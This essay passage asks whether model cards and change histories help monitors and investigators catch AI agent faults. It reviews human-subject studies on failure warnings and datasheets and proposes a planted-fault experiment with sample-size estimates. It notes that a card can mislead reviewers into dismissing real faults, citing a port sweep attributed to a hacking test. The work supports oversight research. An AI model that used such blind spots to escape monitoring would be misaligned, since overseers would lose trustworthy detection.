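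An outdated card causes the opposite problem, because every legitimate update since its publication may look like an anomaly. Updating the card automatically reduces this problem, but it can add only what the company already has in its records, so even a recent card will omit faults that nobody has discovered. OpenAI could not have listed the goblins as a known failure when it launched GPT-5.1, because it had not yet noticed them.

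### Does documentation improve detection?

No published study appears to have measured whether documentation helps a monitor detect misbehaviour. The closest evidence comes from studies of people, some of which did not test whether documentation helps people find faults. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then measured the effect on how much people used the models.

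In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested something closer to a list of known failures. They divided 225 people among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, some participants worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's suggestions, and some saw both the suggestions and warnings about the kinds of item the AI usually got wrong. On reviews and birds, but not satellite images, participants with warnings did significantly better than those working alone. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than participants who saw only the suggestions, so it is less clear how much the warnings themselves contributed.

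The warnings helped people tell two similar woodpeckers apart, but didn't significantly help them judge the reviews the warnings covered, even though a review could only be genuine or fake. For one type of review the AI was right 20% of the time, so always reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. A program could easily apply that rule, which is one reason to think lists of known failures might help an automated monitor more than they helped these participants.

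Cabrera and colleagues also found that people tended to rely more on the AI for items without a warning. This was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was 95% accurate on those items. In monitoring, the same habit could lead a reviewer to overlook a fault that the card does not list.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a set of face photos and a plan to use facial recognition against theft in shops. Eleven also received a datasheet, which is like a model card but describes a dataset. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the other 12. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five.

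In Boyd's study, the datasheet mentioned that the people in the photos had not necessarily agreed to the use of their images, but did not label this as an ethical issue. Two engineers raised it as a concern while reading that passage. Plain facts about how a system was developed may therefore help readers find problems that the document doesn't label as problems.

### An experiment that would settle it

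A direct test would run the same monitor on the same traffic, with and without a card. It could work like this:

1. One team writes a card for an agent, using only what a developer would know before release.
2. A second team adds faults to a large set of ordinary sessions without telling the first team what they are. Some faults match a known failure in the card, some come from an update in its change history, and some are new.
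3. The monitor processes all the sessions twice, once with the card and once without. It may raise the same number of alarms each time, so the card can't win merely by causing more of them.
4. Investigators receive alarms from both runs, with the card available for a random half of the alarms. The researchers record how long they take to find the correct cause.

The researchers would then compare missed faults, false alarms and time to diagnosis. The two teams must work separately, because a card written with the planted faults in mind would reveal them.

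Using the same faults in both runs also reduces the number needed. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of the faults without the card. With the card, it catches another 12% but misses 3% that it caught without it, so the total rises to 69%. About 190 planted faults would give a 90% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With different faults in each run, the experiment would need about 590 per run.

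A documentation field might improve one of the three measures but not the others. A change history would probably shorten diagnosis without preventing many misses, while a list of permitted tools could catch more faults but also flag harmless exceptions. Repeating the test with one field removed at a time would show which fields are worth a developer's effort to maintain.

The researchers should also count the real faults that investigators dismiss because the card seems to explain them. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the port sweep of 27 June 2026, which they attributed to a hacking test. A changelog entry could mislead investigators in the same way if an attack began on the day of an update. Another run with a six-month-old card would show how quickly the card becomes less useful, and whether an outdated card is worse than none.
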